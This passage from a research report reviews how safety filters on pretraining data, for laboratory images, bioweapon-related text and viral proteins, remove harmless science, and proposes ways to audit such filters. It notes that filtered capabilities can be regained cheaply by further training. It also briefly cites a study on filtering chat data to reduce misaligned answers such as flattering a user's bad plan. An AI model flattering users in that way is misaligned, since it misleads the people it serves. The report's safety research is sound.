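The formula cannot be used when a filter removes every image of a concept, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Models trained on LAION-400M still scored 47% to 60% on concepts with a count of zero, about the same as on concepts with one to ten images. The count used a strict threshold, so it probably missed images of some of these concepts. Models can also transfer what they learn from related pictures. The two models trained on CC-3M, which has far less related material, scored only 4% to 5% on concepts with a count of zero.

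### Why the estimate is rough

Udandarao and colleagues compared different concepts within a dataset rather than varying the number of images of a single concept. Many of their rarest concepts were bird species and types of aircraft, which are hard to tell apart however many pictures a model learns from. Models may therefore have done worse on rare concepts partly because those concepts are harder.

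*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet class and how often that class appears in the training data. The correlation was stronger for ordinary classifiers trained on labels, and it weakened as CLIP's training data grew. One reason is that CLIP learns by matching images and captions within a small batch, so a rare class competes with only some of the common classes at a time.

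The two findings can both be right. Udandarao and colleagues averaged many concepts in each frequency band, which shows the overall trend but hides how much individual concepts vary around it. The formula should therefore work better for a field with hundreds of concepts than for a single instrument.

Wen and colleagues also approximated removal by cutting the rare classes in a set of about 450,000 captioned ImageNet pictures to one image each, or to none. A CLIP model trained from scratch failed on those classes. It did much better with a text encoder from an existing CLIP model, but that encoder had been trained with images, probably including images of the same classes. In a related experiment, an encoder trained only on text made the results worse. Knowledge of words alone therefore did not replace the missing pictures.

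Transfer between concepts could make the real loss smaller than the formula predicts. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures whose objects had never appeared together in its training data. When CLIP had to find the picture that matched a caption, it did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. How often the individual objects appeared in the training data predicted how well it did.

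For a picture with two objects, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. Removing 90% of the images of one object therefore has half the effect of removing 90% of the images of both. A model that has learned flasks from kitchen-style photographs and gloves from hospital ones could probably handle a picture with both. But if fume hoods appear almost only in pictures that the filter removes, their rarity limits how well the model handles pictures that include them.

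Other evidence suggests that combinations do matter. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on synthetic images of paired concepts correlated at 0.99 with how much more often the concepts appeared together in training than chance would predict. The accuracy gap was 18%. A laboratory filter would keep images of thermometers in kitchens and remove images of thermometers in flasks, so it would change how often concepts appear together as well as how often each one appears.

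The formula also treats every image of a concept as equally useful. Web datasets contain many near-copies, and removing one has little effect on what a model learns. But a hazard filter removes the images that look most like a laboratory, and the 10% it leaves may be logos, cartoons and close-ups of a single bottle. In that case, the loss would be larger than the formula predicts.

Developers can partly compensate for a shortage of images of particular subjects. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers kept about 1.3 billion of 10 billion pairs, found that web data had too few images of rare objects, and added more. They also sampled common subjects less often during training. But the added images went through the same filters as the rest. If those filters had included a coarse filter for laboratory images, it would have removed any new laboratory images too.

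### A filtering experiment that found no quality cost

Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image generator on the two datasets described earlier, one with the flagged images and one without, and on several others in which up to 9.6% of the images were unsafe. They generated 10,000 pictures with each model, from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe output. The table shows the share of pictures that their main safety classifier, LlavaGuard, labeled unsafe.

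| Training set | Images | Unsafe outputs | Quality scores published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images raised to 9.6% | 8.64 million | 26.4% | Yes |
| Unsafe images raised to 5% | 8.24 million | 25.5% | Yes |
| Unfiltered (1.2% unsafe) | 7.94 million | 20.6% | Yes |
| LlavaGuard's flags removed | 7.85 million | 16.6% | Yes |
| Flags from any of four classifiers removed | 6.69 million | 13.6% | No |
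| Real photographs, LlavaGuard's flags removed | 1.49 million | 23.1% | No |

With harmless prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe whatever the training set. The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe after training on the full dataset and 26.2% after training on a dataset of 1 million images.

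The four classifiers flagged between 1.21% and 12.76% of the full dataset. Filtering out every image that any of them flagged removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, but lowered unsafe outputs by only 3 more percentage points.

Leaving the flagged images in the training data raised the rate of unsafe outputs by 4.1 percentage points. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images but accounted for only 0.8 points of that rise. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points, about three times as much per image. The weapons figure comes from comparing just two models, and the filtered model's unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% across 25 measurements with different random seeds. Still, the result suggests that removing pictures with visible weapons is an inefficient way to prevent a model from drawing weapons. LlavaGuard placed 2.9% of the outputs in its weapons category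 even when the model was trained without the flagged images.

Filtering never brought the unsafe rate close to zero. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model combines individually safe elements into unsafe scenes. Unsafe images that the filter missed can't explain the result, because at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1% of the images that LlavaGuard passed. Using a different text encoder lowered the filtered model's unsafe rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, while further training on a small set of safe images raised it to 25.3%.

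If a model can draw a weapon by assembling it from parts after training without the flagged weapon pictures, it may also be able to draw some laboratory scenes without training on the laboratory pictures. But a plausible drawing can contain scientific errors that a safety classifier would not detect.

### Could the tests have detected a loss in science?

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable quality cost, but their tests could easily have missed a loss in science. The clearest sign is that the main quality score did not worsen when they cut the training set by almost 99%, from 7.94 million images to 100,000. The score went from 27.9 to 26.5, where lower is better. Another measure, calculated on the outputs from the safety prompts, worsened sharply, from 36.4 to 71.1, which suggests less variety. Since the main score did not worsen when almost all the training images were removed, it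 is unlikely to reveal the loss of one small field.

The score is based on everyday scenes from COCO, and the main training sets consisted of AI-generated images. Those sets may have contained few accurate pictures of laboratory work, in which case filtering them would have removed little scientific knowledge.

The published quality scores also leave out the strictest filter, which removed a further 14.7% of the images. Removing the first 1.2% did not measurably lower the scores, but the larger removal might have. A laboratory filter could be even stricter within its field.

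Removing images can reduce the variety of a model's pictures more than their accuracy. In the ImageNet experiment by Rajan and colleagues, models trained only on dogs and their relatives drew the requested animal 79% to 80% of the time, compared with 82% to 83% for models trained on everything. A score for how much of the real pictures' variety the models reproduced fell further, from 0.68 to 0.57 for one model design and from 0.71 to 0.56 for another. A model trained on too few laboratory photographs might similarly draw recognisable laboratories that nearly all look the same.

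Filtering out a broad subject can also affect how a model generates related subjects. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that filtering all images of children out of the training data made some related, harmless concepts harder to generate or changed how the model depicted them. According to the paper, larger datasets should reduce the difficulty but not the changes in depiction. A filter that removes laboratory images might similarly affect depictions of pharmacies, classrooms and hospital wards.

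### How well do models understand scientific images?

Recent benchmarks test what the COCO-based scores don't measure. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 756 questions on organic synthesis and materials science, written by people with laboratory experience. For each question, a model must use evidence such as a photograph of a flask, an instrument reading or a spectrum to say what is happening or what to do next. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41.9%. Newer models may do better.

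These low scores partly reflect how hard the questions are. On 100 of them, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. The models did worst at judging the steps after a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, where they averaged 34.9%. The three best models' most common errors were misreading the evidence and making a decision that conflicted with it.

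Models are similarly weak in materials science. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,500 questions about images that reveal a material's structure and properties. Models did worse as the questions required more expertise and finer visual perception.

A model may score low because the relevant pictures were scarce even before filtering, so it is more informative to add scientific images and measure the change. Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPENMEDREASON* with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. They trained one version on existing medical questions and another on the same questions plus new ones about figures from biomedical papers.

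| Test | Before training | Without journal figures | With journal figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own benchmark | 47.1% | 48.2% | 77.4% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 62.9% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 22.6% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| JAMA (cases from a medical journal) | 35.3% | 36.9% | 38.4% |

Training on the journal figures raised the model's score on the team's own benchmark by 29 points, but that benchmark used the same kind of questions and figures as the new training material. On the three outside tests, the gains were 1.1 to 3.5 points. The new material also included written explanations, so even those gains may not come from the pictures. The base model had already learned from many other images, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if pathology had been missing from its training from the start.

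In *PhenoLIP*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model on about 525,000 images of phenotypes (observable traits and abnormalities) and a structured vocabulary of the same phenotypes. The model classified phenotypes 8.85% more accurately than BiomedCLIP, an earlier medical model trained on 15 million image-text pairs. The images and the vocabulary may both have contributed, so this result also doesn't separate the effect of images from that of text.

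### Which skills depend on images?

Models can answer many questions about images without seeing them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

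A large loss of visual skill can cause only a small drop in score on a benchmark of this kind. Suppose a model scores 60% with the pictures and 45% without them. If a filter halved the benefit the model gets from the pictures, its score would fall to 52.5%. A reader might mistake that for a small decline in medical knowledge, when the model had lost half of its useful visual skill on the test.

Seeing the image helps models much more in some subjects than in others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image.

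Models' laboratory judgement appears to depend heavily on the picture. When Li and colleagues replaced the images in 100 questions with images from other questions, the models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The wrong picture may have misled the models, so this drop probably exaggerates how much the right picture helped. Similarly, according to a review of chemistry benchmarks in *ChemArgus* (2026), models lose points because they miss what is in the images, not because they lack general knowledge.

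A model can probably learn from text what a reagent does, the usual order of steps in a synthesis, and which diagnosis fits a written case history. Text is less useful for learning to recognise a cloudy layer in a separating funnel, a badly assembled condenser or an abnormal pattern of cells, because even a detailed description leaves the model to work out what these things look like.

Reading a scientific figure takes knowledge from both text and images. In the caption-matching task in *Benchmarking Cross-Scale Perception Ability of Large Multimodal Models in Material Science* (2026), a model must pick the right caption for a figure from four that differ subtly. The differences can be in the material, the method or the numbers. Text can teach the model what those terms mean, but the model still needs the figure to choose between the captions.

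## What do experiments on text and protein data show about collateral loss?

The closest published tests of collateral loss used text and protein sequences instead of images. In each one, researchers removed data on a dangerous subject, or a harmless stand-in for one, before training, then measured the model's skill in that subject and in other, harmless ones. The models still learned most harmless skills, but the experiments show that fields close to the removed subject are most at risk and that broad tests can easily miss a loss there.

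### Four experiments

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025, revised 2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of language models. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions that are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to such weapons. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), whether or not its data was filtered.

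In their experiment on weapons-related documents at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues also gave the filtered and unfiltered datasets the same number of examples, by drawing the filtered one from a larger pool.

Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to keep biology, the neighbouring field.

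Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn to fill in missing amino acids in a protein's sequence, much as a language model can fill in missing words. They removed viral proteins from the pretraining data with filters of different widths. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and any other proteins that closely resembled them.

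| Study | Data removed | Targeted skill lost | Harmless skill lost | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, two main filters | 8.4% of documents in the main training phase, 5.0% or 9.4% in the final phase | WMDP-Bio, options shown: 43.0% to 34.0% or 35.4%; options hidden: 36.3% to 26.8% or 24.4% | 0.1 or 1.7 points on MMLU | 6.9 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Not published | WMDP: 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant loss at the chosen threshold | "Medium" |
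| Rathi and Radford | 3% to 50% of tokens in one comparison | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | 61 million to 1.8 billion |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 0.11% to 4.8% of proteins | Worse predictions of viral proteins at every size | Almost none on non-viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion |

MMLU is a standard exam that covers 57 subjects, from law to virology. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP, the larger test that includes WMDP-Bio. The 33% reduction in harmful ability that Chen and colleagues headline is a reduction in the model's margin over guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

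### Harmless text that the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues began with 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on biology relevant to weapons. The terms included "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and the name of a common liquid for growing cells. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This is the nearest equivalent in text to a coarse image filter, because it reacts to a field's vocabulary much as an image filter might react to glassware.

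The list flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training corpus, but about 53% of the harmless documents, mostly general biology, in a separate test. That test used papers that experts had sorted, along with versions rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The list caught 98% of the weapons-related documents, and 58% of the documents it flagged were weapons-related. The 53% figure follows from these two rates and the number of documents of each kind. The rate for ordinary web pages about biology may be lower, because short pages are less likely than research papers to contain two listed terms.

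A second stage was meant to correct such mistakes. A small language model, trained on examples of weapons-related and general biology, scored each flagged document, and those scoring above a threshold were removed. A threshold of 0.5 cleared about 89% of the flagged documents in the main corpus, which suggests that most of them were harmless. But for one of the two main filters, the researchers used a threshold of 0.0105, so even documents with very low scores could be removed.

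The documents removed at that lower threshold included a news report about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from being copied. They also included useful medical text, such as a short article on combining antibiotics. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false positive rates. They did not measure these rates on the training data itself because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

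Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier. The cheapest to run searched for names on a list, while the most expensive used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against written rules. The researchers tested them on harmful documents and harmless ones about chemistry and biology, all written by a language model. Telling these apart was a harder and more relevant test than separating text about weapons from everyday text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and a much smaller model trained for the task came second with 0.94.

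The ranking did not carry over to training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the smaller model and tried adding Claude's judgement as a second step. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A laboratory image classifier that does well on tidy test photographs could fail on web images for the same reason.

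### Could the tests miss a loss in biology?

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering caused no apparent overall loss outside biology. The more detailed scores below come from the page for their unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, published by EleutherAI, the research group that led the study.

| Filter | Removed in main phase | Removed in final phase | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU |
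|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| List and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| List alone, then list and classifier in the final phase, threshold 0.0105 | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List alone in both phases | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

MMLU is a weak test of how filtering affected knowledge of ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues classed only four of its 57 subjects as biology: virology, medical genetics, high-school biology and college biology. If every subject counted equally, a 10-point loss in all four would lower the average by only 0.7 points. The 1.7-point drop under the strictest filter could therefore reflect a 24-point loss in biology and none elsewhere, or a small loss in every subject.

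Small differences in the MMLU scores may also be due to chance. The model whose filter removed the least data scored lower than one whose filter removed several times as much. The study's wider average, which adds three tests of common sense and reading, rose from 56.1% to 57.9% under one filter, but this is poor evidence that filtering improved the model. Most of the rise came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and brief training on multiple-choice questions changed that test's score by 8 to 10 points.

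In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI said it was surprised that removing about 10% of the data did so little harm. It came to see removing too little as a more common concern than removing too much. The scores support this for general ability, but much more weakly for fields close to the filter's target, where the word list flagged about half of the harmless documents.

### The neighbouring field

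Chen and colleagues tested chemistry and biology separately from the rest of MMLU because they expected an overly strict filter to harm performance in those subjects first. As expected, overly strict filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. With their best filter, however, they found a threshold that lowered the harmful score without a significant drop in performance in those subjects or on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU as a whole. Mathematics results varied across thresholds without a clear pattern.

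That result depends on a classifier that can tell weapons-related chemistry from ordinary chemistry. The harmless documents used to choose the classifier were based on MMLU chemistry and biology questions, the same source as the harmless science test. The filter may therefore have done better on exam-style science than it would on laboratory manuals or safety notices.

The medical experiment shows a similar pattern. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and removing individual medical tokens also slightly reduced their skill in biology. Medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary, which makes them hard for a classifier to separate exactly.

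The protein study appears to be an exception. Its widest filter removed 2.36 million sequences. About 1.93 million of these were not viral and were removed only because they resembled viral proteins, much as a coarse image filter removes images of teaching laboratories. Yet the average error on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 nats (a unit of prediction error) of the unfiltered model's at every model size. Removing viral proteins even made the two largest models 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

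But this average could also hide a loss on the removed lookalikes. They made up about 3.9% of the non-viral proteins, so a random test set of 3,000 would contain roughly 120 of them. If the model's error on those rose by 0.1 nats, the average would rise by only 0.004, too little to notice. A separate score for the lookalikes would show whether the model got worse on them, and an image study would need the same kind of score for harmless laboratory photographs.

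Maiwald and colleagues found that most of the damage to the models' predictions for viral proteins was among human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. Among virus families with enough test sequences, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the damage in the largest model trained without viral proteins. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviruses best, which left the most room for those predictions to get worse. Because HIV is a major subject of medical research, a biologist could reasonably regard much of this loss as collateral.

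### Smaller cuts and replacement text

A narrower filter can achieve much of the effect of a broad one. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the filter with the 0.5 threshold removed about a ninth as many documents from the main corpus as the word list did, but it achieved 61% of the word list's reduction on WMDP-Bio. In the protein study's 650-million-parameter models, the narrowest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, and a filter that removed 42 times as many sequences raised it by 0.161 nats.

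The narrower protein filters also did little damage beyond their targets. Models trained without some viral families predicted most of the remaining families about as well as before. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between the filters may not be reliable.

Another way to reduce the loss is to remove only parts of a document. Rathi and Radford's classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides, because a word such as "virus" can refer to medicine or computing. They then either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. One page in the classifier's training data was about growing plants in water, and only one sentence mentioned bacteria on vegetables. A token filter can hide a few words on such a page and leave the rest, whereas a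 document filter has to keep or drop the whole page.

The researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of all tokens removed. When both methods reduced medical skill equally, token filtering harmed biology skill less. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering also removed far more medical skill. After token filtering, a model of this size predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth after document filtering.

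O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep about as much scientific text as before filtering by replacing the documents they removed. They did this for the model that scored 44.8% on MMLU, in the final training phase, which had a large share of academic papers. The replacements were documents that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so most were probably harmless text from the same fields.

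With the word list alone in both phases, the MMLU score was 43.2%. The higher score suggests that adding replacement documents may help, but the researchers also removed fewer documents. A model trained with the classifier in both phases scored 43.9%, but its filter removed less from the main corpus. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from replacement, or whether the difference was due to chance.

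### Larger models lose more

In both the medical and the protein experiments, filtering reduced skill in the removed field more for larger models than for smaller ones. A larger model can learn more from each kind of data, so it loses more when that data is missing. For example, when Maiwald and colleagues increased the model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36% of that improvement, but they made 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement on non-viral proteins.

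This explanation doesn't depend on the data being dangerous, so it could also apply to harmless images. If a filter wrongly removes most images of ordinary laboratory work, a large model might fall further behind a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data than a small one would. A developer who tested a filter only on small models could therefore underestimate the collateral loss. The earlier results for CLIP are a reason for caution, though, because accuracy depended less on how often a concept appeared when models were trained on the largest dataset compared.

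### How easily can the lost skill be restored?

Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered protein models further on the removed sequences and restored most of what the models had lost. Assuming the sequences were available, this cost less than 80 dollars in computing time for the largest model and less for smaller ones. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the error rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger change than filtering had caused.

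The effect of filtering lasted longer in the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, which still scored below the unfiltered model after further training on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology papers. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost about 50 dollars, so money is a small obstacle for anyone who has suitable text.

In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data. The model retained or could easily regain some of the ability that the filtering was meant to remove, but its predictions were still too unreliable for practical misuse.

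Easy restoration is useful when the lost knowledge is harmless science. A developer who finds that a filter has weakened a model's knowledge of chemistry could train the model further on vetted chemistry data. But the developer first has to notice the loss and then obtain the vetted data.

### What carries over to images?

An image filter usually keeps or drops each picture whole, as a document filter does with text. A token filter can hide the name of a toxin and keep the rest of a page on food safety. The document-level results are therefore the better guide to images, and they showed the greater loss in the neighbouring field. Developers could blur or crop part of a picture, but a coarse laboratory filter flags the whole scene.

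Text also repeats its facts more than pictures do. Textbooks, encyclopaedias and homework sites all explain how cells divide, so a model can still learn this after many biology documents are removed. This may be one reason MMLU scores changed so little. A badly assembled condenser or an unusual tissue sample may appear in only a few photographs, each from a different angle. Common objects such as beakers appear in many pictures, so the loss should be smaller for them. By the formula in the previous section, removing 53% of a field's images, the share the word list flagged in its test, would lower accuracy on that field's concepts by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

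Replacing the removed images would probably be harder too. The second classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could clear a document because the text showed what it was about. As explained earlier, an image classifier rarely has such evidence, so it would clear fewer harmless images, leaving fewer good replacements.

A language model can also use a fact missing from its training data if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A user could likewise show a model a reference photograph, but this helps only if the model can already detect the relevant details.

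Filtering may sometimes weaken only a model's ability to make fine distinctions. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without most laboratory pictures might similarly recognise a laboratory but confuse the instruments in it. Testing only whether the model can identify the type of room would miss this.

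The text results also give developers a reason to choose broad filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas behaviour such as abusive language doesn't depend on precise facts, so removing examples of it may not prevent it. Their models never trained on images, so their evidence does not show that photographs of ordinary laboratories contain the knowledge a developer wants to remove. They list multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, as a subject for future work.

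## How can a filter be audited and narrowed?

To measure how much harmless science a filter removes, a developer can collect harmless images from each field, run the filter on them and count how many survive. This does not require training a model. The earlier invented corpus of 1 billion images had about 2 million harmless laboratory pictures to test. Counting the hazardous images that a filter misses is much harder because they are so rare. The filter missed 50 in that corpus, so a random sample of a million surviving images would probably contain none of them.

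### Measuring the loss in each field

An audit could have four steps:

1. Gather harmless images from each field, such as bench chemistry, pathology and mechanical engineering.
2. Run the filter on them, with the threshold and captions it would use on the real corpus.
3. Calculate the pass rate for each field, with its margin of error.
4. Ask experts to inspect a sample of the removed images.

If the filter removes a share p of a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

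1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Harmless images tested | Margin if the filter removes 30% | Margin if the filter removes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

A hundred images per field are enough to detect that a filter removes about a third of one field and almost none of another. Detecting smaller differences requires more images. With 1,000 images from each of two fields and losses of around 30%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points.

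The formula assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same website often resemble each other. Suppose an auditor takes 50 images from each of 20 websites, and the filter's decisions within a site have a correlation of 0.1. Those 1,000 images are as informative as about 170 independent ones, and the margin of error at a 30% loss grows from 2.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Taking a few images from each of many sites avoids most of this problem.

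If laboratory pictures make up 0.2% of a corpus, an auditor would have to look through about 500,000 random images to find 1,000. Searching the captions is faster but misses pictures with poor captions, and a CLIP search misses pictures that CLIP doesn't recognise. Combining both searches with a list of university, hospital and journal websites should miss fewer. The auditor should take the images from the corpus before the hazard filter runs, since stock photographs of laboratories may get different scores from pictures taken in working laboratories.

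### What should the experts check?

Liang and colleagues had clinical experts check the filter they used to collect medical figures for PhenoLIP, although it filtered for relevance, not danger. The filter sorted figures from journal articles into 400 clusters of similar images. People looked at ten images from each cluster and discarded the clusters that consisted mainly of charts, icons, logos and the like. The experts then labelled 500 random images from the unfiltered data as medical or non-medical, and the team compared those labels with the filter's decisions. The filter's precision was 96.2% and its recall was 93.5%, so it wrongly removed 6.5% of the medical images.

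A random sample worked there because medical pictures are common in medical journals. In a web corpus, 500 random images would include about one laboratory photograph, so the auditor has to sample each field separately.

Experts should also label the images before they see the filter's decisions. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *LlavaGuard*, asked people to review the classifier's assessments. The reviewers agreed with 88% of its safety ratings, but seeing those ratings may have made them more likely to agree.

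For each harmless image removed, the experts should record whether the filter misread it or applied its policy correctly, since the two problems need different remedies. They will find few real hazards in the sample. In the invented corpus, 500 random removals from the laboratory field would contain, on average, less than one hazardous image.

A developer with several filters also needs to know which one removed each image. *Beyond the Model* (2026) describes an open-source tool that does this for hospital records by comparing the data before and after each filtering step. According to the paper, total counts can mislead because losing a few heart-rate readings hardly matters, but a patient may have only one or two blood tests in an entire stay. Similarly, removing a few images could eliminate most of the photographs of an unusual instrument if the data contains only a handful.

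The same records would let auditors search for mistakes among the removed images. Aubin and colleagues inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known explicit pictures to find others that their filters had missed. An auditor could instead start from harmless pictures of fume hoods or culture plates and look for similar pictures among the removed images.

### A training test with three runs

Helff and colleagues measured what a model loses when a general safety filter removes images, which a pass rate doesn't show. They trained the same image classifier twice, once on all of ImageNet and once without the roughly 20,000 images that LlavaGuard rated unsafe. The filter removed up to 55% of the images in some classes, including assault rifles, missiles and syringes.

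| Test | Full ImageNet | Filtered ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes | 67.2% ± 0.5 | 67.4% ± 0.4 |
| Ten most heavily filtered classes | 53.6% ± 3.5 | 46.9% ± 4.8 |

This is the most direct published evidence that an image filter can reduce accuracy on particular classes while leaving overall accuracy unchanged. A loss of 6.7 points in ten classes lowers an average over 1,000 classes by 0.07 points. The loss is also larger than the earlier formula predicts, since that formula gives at most 3.5 points when a filter removes 55% of a concept's images. The formula came from CLIP models, and Wen and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers like this one depend more on how often a class appears. But the margins of error overlap, so the true loss could be much smaller. Some of the syringe pictures may also have shown drug use and others ordinary medicine.

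Two runs can't fully separate the effect of losing particular images from the effect of having less data. A third run solves this. The developer trains the same model on:

- the full corpus
- the corpus after the hazard filter
- the corpus after removing the same number of images at random

The gap between the full and random runs shows how much performance drops from having less data, and the gap between the random and filtered runs shows any further drop from losing those particular images. The CC12M experiment described earlier did not include a random run.

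An experiment on text shows how much the random run can matter. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) filtered 1,000 chat examples to make models less likely to choose misaligned answers, such as flattering a user who has a bad plan. Their filter removed 244, so they also removed 244 at random for comparison. The table shows how much misalignment each version of the data added.

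| Model | No filtering | Filtered | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0205 | 0.0092 | 0.0408 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0128 | 0.0117 | 0.0073 |

With GPT-4.1, random removal did better than the filter, though the differences were tiny and the researchers had no tested explanation for them. Without the last column, the filter would appear to have helped both models by choosing the right examples.

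All three runs should have the same number of training steps. Friedrich and colleagues trained every model for 100,000 steps of 256 images each, or 25.6 million images in total. Each picture therefore appeared about 3.2 times in training with the full dataset and 3.8 times with the most strictly filtered one. Fixing the number of steps keeps the computing equal but repeats the images in the smaller dataset more often, which is another reason to include the random run.

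The science test must be large enough to detect a plausible loss. By the earlier formula, removing 30% of a field's images lowers the score by about 0.9 to 1.5 points. LabOPBench, the laboratory benchmark described earlier, has 756 questions. If one model was right and the other wrong on a fifth of them, the margin of error on the difference in their scores would be about 3 points, so the benchmark would probably not detect the loss. A developer would need several thousand questions, or a deliberately harsher filter that causes a larger loss.

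Auditors also need to score different skills separately. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing viral proteins harmed predictions of how mutations affect a protein's fitness more than it harmed predictions of its stability. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size on the same tests, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the tests 20,000 times. Resampling doesn't measure random variation between training runs, which a developer can only estimate by repeating the runs.

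### A second classifier for flagged images

A fast filter can screen the whole corpus and pass only the flagged images to a slower, more accurate model. In the invented corpus, the first filter flags about 1.6 million images. SafeVision, a classifier by Xu and colleagues, takes 0.313 seconds per image when it also explains its decision. At that speed, one machine would check the flagged images in about six days but need almost ten years to check all one billion images.

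Suppose the second model clears 90% of the harmless images that were flagged and mistakenly clears 5% of the flagged hazardous ones. The loss of harmless laboratory images would fall from 30% to 3%, and the filter would catch about 900 of the 1,000 hazardous images instead of 950.

Real results could be worse, because the second model gets the same picture and caption and may make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's text experiment, adding a stronger model as a second step did not improve the result. The second model also can't catch hazardous images that the first model missed, so the first model has to be sensitive enough to flag them.

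### Agreement between classifiers

Another remedy is to remove an image only when several classifiers flag it. This protects harmless images but misses more hazards, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, requiring two flags instead of one would have cut the additional removals from 14.7% to 1.0%.

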